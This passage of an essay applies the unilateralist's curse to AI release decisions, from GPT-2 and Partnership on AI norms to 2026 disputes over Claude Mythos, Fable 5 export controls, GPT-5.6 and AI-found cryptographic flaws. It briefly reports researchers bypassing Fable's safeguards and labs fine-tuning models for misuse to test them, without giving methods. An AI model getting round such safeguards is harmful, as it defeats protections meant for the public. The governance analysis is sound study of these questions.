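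EFF's criticism of the process was stronger. OpenAI had given a few journalists access before the announcement but hadn't offered it to academic researchers, and it had published a short list of risks instead of a detailed assessment. EFF also rejected the comparison with computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes after the repair, because no company could repair people's tendency to believe plausible text and OpenAI had set no date for a full release. EFF wanted researchers to have access and a wider group of experts to discuss such decisions beforehand. This proposal is close to the remedy of deliberation, and OpenAI later moved towards it by giving four research institutions access to its unreleased models.

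Sharing a model with partners is risky because it could leak from anyone who has a copy. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and say that each agreement took extensive negotiation.

Howard made the case for releasing GPT-2 but said he didn't know whether OpenAI should. He thought the people most likely to do serious harm, such as a foreign government trying to sway an election, could easily afford to train their own model, so withholding GPT-2 would mainly deprive small organisations that might help build defences. But he also valued the few months of "breathing room" before someone else replicated it. His argument is strongest for rich attackers and weaker for spammers and harassers who could use a free model but would never pay to train one.

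### From a dinner to six recommendations

In early March 2019 the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, held a dinner with OpenAI to discuss the problem. Guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary company with a risky new system, such as one that generated realistic video or found software flaws automatically. In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report that a panel might only be able to delay publication by months or years, because other laboratories could reach the same result and release it. They suggest judging a review by what defenders could do with the extra time.

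A poll of 20 researchers found no agreement on whether to keep publishing openly, review papers first or share them within trusted groups. They did agree that any restrictions on publication should follow common rules rather than each organisation's own. That agreement matters more for the curse than the disagreement, because if organisations review work separately, the most permissive process determines what gets published.

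The Partnership continued its consultation in May 2020 with two workshops, co-hosted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) supports stricter norms but lists several ways they could go wrong. Companies could hide results to protect their profits and call it responsibility. Reviewers could shut out researchers from marginalised groups, and rejected work could move underground, where it would get less scrutiny. The institute thought this last danger was small because AI researchers need recognised publications to advance their careers, but the Brown students released their model with only a blog post and a download link.

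One of its proposals would counter the curse within a single journal. Each reviewer would score how likely various harms were, weight the scores by severity and add them up, and the journal would average the reviewers' totals. If the average exceeded a set limit, the journal would reject the paper or check it further. But authors could still take the paper to another journal, as happened with the horsepox paper. The institute also wanted journals to publish lists of rejected papers with reasons, to expose bias, but listing dangerous work would help attackers find it.

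Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations, beginning with those for individual researchers. It recommends that they report more in their papers, including what is new, why they did the work, what its consequences might be and how much computing it used. The computing figure helps others judge who could replicate the result. The paper also recommends that researchers make it normal to discuss harmful consequences with colleagues.

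Two recommendations are for the people who run laboratories and research groups, who should review possible harms early, while a project can still change, and praise researchers who point out risks. The last two are for conferences and journals. Peer reviewers should check whether authors have thought seriously about consequences, but should not decide whether the work is too dangerous to publish. A separate panel from several disciplines should decide that for high-risk papers, and consider removing details, releasing in stages or limiting access to the code.

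The document cites Bostrom on information hazards but never mentions the unilateralist's curse. It leaves decisions with authors, their employers and individual publication venues, and gives nobody authority over the whole field, though it suggests exploring an advisory body like the NSABB. It notes that AI research sometimes bypasses peer review. This gap is serious because neither OpenAI nor the Brown team needed a journal's approval.

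The Partnership on AI came closer to describing the curse on its project page, with the example of a company that delays a release to work on safeguards while a competitor launches a similar system without them. The Partnership also suggests that researchers who fear losing credit if they wait could publish a cryptographic hash of their paper, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but can later prove that the paper existed. This would reduce the pressure to publish first, though it wouldn't affect someone who sincerely thinks that release is safe.

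### When does publishing help attackers more than defenders?

OpenAI and its critics disagreed about how much publication helps attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest estimating this by asking whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a result but couldn't have discovered it. Releasing code extends this group to less skilled people, and releasing weights extends it to those who can't afford to train the model.

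The same questions apply to defenders, but it also matters how many people will work on a solution, whether one exists and how easily it will spread. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the maker can write a repair within weeks and send it to every user. AI misuse frequently exploits social habits that are much harder to change. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone. Companies can't easily stop employees from recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their framework leaves out the wider benefits of science, so a paper that reduces security may still be worth publishing.

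They also reject the argument that publication does no harm because someone else will publish soon. They say researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, which is very close to the principle of conformity. If six groups each release a model because the other five might, together they cause the releases they used as an excuse. The rule is harder to accept when another group's release is certain and imminent, because waiting then achieves little beyond setting an example, which was Leahy's reason for withholding his model.

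Researchers were fairly open to restrictions. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The survey ran in September and October 2019, between the last two GPT-2 releases. Of the respondents, 59% supported review before publication for work with some chance of causing harm. While 84% said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model, which OpenAI had withheld. Only 17% of the researchers contacted took part, and those with strong views on AI policy may have been more likely to reply.

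### What survives in 2025 and 2026

Leahy later co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company, which published an internal policy on information hazards in 2022. The policy classes information as secret, private or public, depending on who may know it. A policy like this can stop one enthusiastic employee from deciding for a whole company, but it doesn't bind other companies.

Several practices from the GPT-2 period have become routine. OpenAI published a model card with GPT-2, a short document describing the model's limits and biases, and large developers now issue much longer ones. They also commonly let outside experts test a model before release. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required a statement on broader impacts in 2020 and replaced it the following year with a checklist that authors still complete. The AI field has no equivalent of the NSABB for judging which papers are too dangerous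 to publish.

Leading American companies generally keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models, and in 2026 some have withheld models altogether. Keeping the weights private also protects their business, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the companies are acting out of caution, as the Montreal institute feared. Many other developers, especially in China, publish the weights of their best models.

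Developers now rarely release one model size at a time, months apart. OpenAI didn't publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI trained the model for misuse to see what an attacker could achieve, much as the Middlebury researchers had done with GPT-2. It then released both sizes on the same day.

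## Who should be able to block a release?

When too many people can release something, an obvious remedy is to give someone a veto, but then one person's mistake can block a good release. Suppose a release would do good (V* = +1), and five reviewers judge it with the same independent errors as in the original model. Each wrongly objects about 16% of the time. If one objection is enough, they block the release about 58% of the time. Five holders would release something equally harmful just as often. If blocking requires a majority, at least three reviewers must wrongly object, which happens about 3% of the time.

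Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this spoiler case with the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They accept that national interest explains some of these vetoes, but think others may come from honest disagreement about the common good.

The table compares rules for five people who each favour a release whenever their own estimate is above zero.

| Rule | Good release blocked (V* = +1) | Harmful release goes ahead (V* = −1) |
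|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 0.01% | 57.8% |
| One chosen person decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority decides | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Any two can block | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| Any one can block | 57.8% | 0.01% |

A cautious panel might accept losing many good releases to prevent one disaster. If good and harmful releases are equally common, the individual veto beats a majority vote once a harmful release does about 18 times as much harm as blocking a good one. But requiring two objections beats the individual veto until the ratio reaches about 150. Someone could argue for a ratio that high for a pandemic virus. For most papers and models, a worried panel would do better to require two objections.

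The choice of rule matters less when reviewers share errors. If half the variance of each reviewer's error is common to all five, the individual veto blocks the good release about 41% of the time and a majority vote blocks it about 11% of the time. If the whole error is common, every rule in the table blocks it 16% of the time. Reviewers who work for one agency and have read the same briefing may be close to having fully shared errors.

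### Choosing who decides

Letting one party decide removes both the curse and the spoiler problem, because nobody else's judgement counts, but it also loses what everyone else knows. Bostrom and colleagues prefer to start with existing institutions, which people already accept. Their example is a non-binding agreement among scientific journals in the early 2000s to screen papers for potential misuse and seek outside advice. It followed two studies that some people thought could help bioweapon makers.

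If no institution exists, the holders can pause their work and create one. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

National law is a limited solution because the curse also applies between countries. Even if every scientist obeys her own government, the country that rates the work most highly is the most likely to allow it, so twenty governments with independent errors would be no safer than twenty individuals.

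A majority vote follows the median estimate, so one wildly optimistic holder can't decide the outcome alone. But the holders have to find each other and then honour the result. An imagined vote avoids both difficulties, but each holder has to guess what the others think. People tend to assume that others agree with them, so their guesses will often be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues think the exercise still helps, provided that the most optimistic holders realise they are unusually optimistic.

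They leave open who should vote. The people able to act are often easy to identify, but restricting the vote to them biases the result. Some people who could have acquired the ability stopped because they decided the project was a bad idea, so the remaining voters are disproportionately enthusiasts. A vote among companies able to train the most powerful AI models would have this bias.

A vote could include everyone competent to judge, or everyone the decision affects, rather than only the holders. If two of three holders favour a release that almost all of the millions affected oppose, a vote of the three seems hard to defend. Some holders should arguably be excluded too. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a project to alter the climate, one of which intends to go ahead whatever the result. Letting that nation vote gives it influence over the others without limiting what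 it can do itself.

### Ellsberg and the objection from history

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government study of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong. If he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

Bostrom and colleagues raise this case against their own principle and concede that following it throughout history might not have improved the world. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes that concession its main argument. Its other examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. The post argues that people who defy a group already face punishment, lost funding and pressure to stay loyal, so adding a principle of conformity would mostly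 slow progress.

One reply is that history may mislead us, because people remember the mavericks who were right. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg. This second reply is a little too convenient, since anyone who already thinks Ellsberg was right can easily choose an electorate that would have agreed with him.

Their better reply is that the curse can be real even if unilateral action has done more good than harm. When churches and governments suppress too much, a bias towards acting alone may bring the amount published closer to the right level. Science now rewards originality, so much of that suppression may be gone. The dispute is therefore empirical, and the answer could differ by field. Even according to the post, sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, though well-meaning individuals are a minor factor there. The H5N1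 and horsepox disputes suggest otherwise, because the scientists involved thought they were protecting public health.

A commenter on the post points out that many of the people who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers exposed. They didn't share Ellsberg's aim, so the model, which assumes a shared aim, doesn't describe them. This is also a reason to be wary of vetoes, since the government that would have blocked Ellsberg had its own conduct to hide.

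### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it would not sell to the public. Anthropic wrote in the system card, the document describing the model's abilities and tests, that a "large increase in capabilities" had led to the decision. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction sounded necessary to him.

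Anthropic could decide alone whether to release Mythos because, as with GPT-2 in 2019, nobody else was known to have an equivalent model. But outsiders had few ways to check its judgement. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also complained that Anthropic had released too little detail to explain why almost none of the flaws had been patched.

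Some secrecy was justified here, because publishing details of thousands of unpatched flaws to satisfy critics would have helped attackers. The software industry's convention, according to Anthropic, is to disclose a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, so that users have time to update. A trusted outsider could still have examined the flaws privately and reported whether the claims were accurate.

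Anthropic had commercial reasons both to withhold the model and to release it. Withholding it lost Anthropic customers, but calling a product too dangerous to sell is also good advertising, and Anthropic still charged partners $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they fed in and $125 per million the model produced. On 9 June, just over a week after filing confidentially to sell shares on the stock market, it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public (Fortune, 2026). The timing doesn't establish a motive, since better safeguards would also explain the release.

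By then, defenders waiting for access to Mythos no longer depended on Anthropic's decision alone. The White House, citing concerns about security and computing capacity, had opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to about 70 more companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing was "not a constraint", Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports.

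### The interventions of June 2026

Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to it or to Mythos 5, a less restricted version for trusted partners. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including foreign employees of Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

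Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the danger. An administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, 2026). According to S&P Global, the head of the export control bureau later told members of Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

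The legal authority for the order was doubtful. Commerce cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about items that might reach foreign military intelligence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it unprecedented to use these grounds for a worldwide licence requirement. The department had previously held that using software remotely was not an export, and a bill to let it regulate remote access was still before Congress. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to say that Anthropic has released the technology to Fable's users, because they get answers to their questions but never see the model's weights. An Anthropic customer sued to overturn the order.

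Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions on 26 June. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless requests than before.

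Two White House offices asked OpenAI, rather than ordering it, to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. An executive order of 2 June had called for voluntary government testing of powerful models before release. OpenAI gave about 20 companies access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and released the model publicly on 9 July after further tests.

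The participants disagreed about whether this was a veto. A source called the outcome a green light, but a White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official added that the June order barred any mandatory licensing of AI releases. Yet Commerce had imposed a licence requirement on OpenAI's rival Anthropic ten days after that order, so OpenAI probably didn't regard the request as entirely optional. It complied but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", as Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports.

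When both the developer and the state must approve a release, it has to pass two judges. In the model, adding an independent second judge cuts the chance of a harmful release from 16% to 2.5%, but raises the chance of blocking a good one from 16% to 29%. The Fable order looks more like the mistake of blocking a good release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also says the government's testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

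Some of the harm fell on defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors after the suspension. OpenAI's delay of about two weeks was less disruptive because the public didn't yet depend on GPT-5.6. This difference gives a government that wants the power to block models a good reason to use it before release.

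The Fable order also shows why people who favour some kind of veto worry about concentrated power. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought limits on their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Some observers saw the June order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its models were. The public could not judge between these views because the order came in a confidential letter that gave few reasons. In the H5N1 dispute, by contrast, the NSABB had published its votes and the arguments on both sides.

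Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a law would also need to protect releases that embarrass the government, or officials could use it to block disclosures like Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

In July 2026 Anthropic published two new attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Claude Mythos Preview had found both. One was against HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the estimated work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. The other was against AES, a very widely used cipher, weakened to 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling. It was 200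 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks on that weakened version.

Anthropic published full papers because neither result threatened a system in use. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the complete AES cipher was unaffected. The company had still told HAWK's designers in June and shared advance copies with the US government and industry. It also asked what researchers should do if a model found an attack with immediate real-world consequences.

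Five months later, Anthropic and OpenAI faced that question. On 5 December they announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) did not name the algorithms or give the methods or exact dates of discovery. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which aims to resist attacks by quantum computers.

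Here either of the two known holders could have published alone. If publishing the methods was harmful (V* = −1), at least one of two companies acting independently would have published them about 29% of the time. If the companies had pooled their estimates and followed the average, they would have published about 8% of the time. It isn't public whether they reasoned together before going to the government, but a joint statement is at least evidence that neither was racing the other to publish.

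They also took a middle course between full publication and silence. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) had told the most sensitive US networks to adopt post-quantum cryptography immediately, and both companies supported the call. Users could begin to protect themselves without knowing how the attacks worked. The announcement still carried an idea hazard, since capable researchers elsewhere could learn from it that there was something to find. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. That gave the public some outside confirmation, but it also narrowed the search a little further.

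Under this arrangement, few people had a say in a decision that affected almost everyone who uses the internet. A government that gathers foreign intelligence also has a reason to keep a weakness secret for longer than defenders would want. In this case, the US government urged people to move away from the vulnerable systems, which suggests it was not planning to exploit them secretly. Governments that were not consulted have less reason to be reassured than those that were.

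### How long can a veto last?

As with GPT-2, blocking one holder of a result works only until another group reaches it. The joint statement acknowledges that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument is a good reason to keep looking for weaknesses, but not necessarily to publish the methods, because defenders may need only a few months' delay.

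GPT-5.6, which has "Mythos-like" capability, reached its first outside partners eleven weeks after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview. The US government could influence that release because OpenAI is an American company. It has much less influence over Chinese developers, which make most of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models trail the leading closed ones by some months. A US veto can therefore delay public access to a dangerous capability by months, perhaps longer if the vetoed model is well ahead of anything on sale, but probably not by many years.

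The Fable episode is limited evidence about this lag, because Kimi K2.7 matched only one narrow demonstration, which Anthropic says required none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Still, once an open-weight model with those abilities is released, users can remove its safeguards and no government can recall the copies.

Whether a few months is enough depends on the repair. The 90-day convention for software flaws would fit within that time, but Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched, which suggests that finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them. Replacing cryptography takes longer. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years and still expect it to take until the first half of 2027. Organisations with older systems and fewer engineers may still be vulnerable when someone else finds the same weaknesses.
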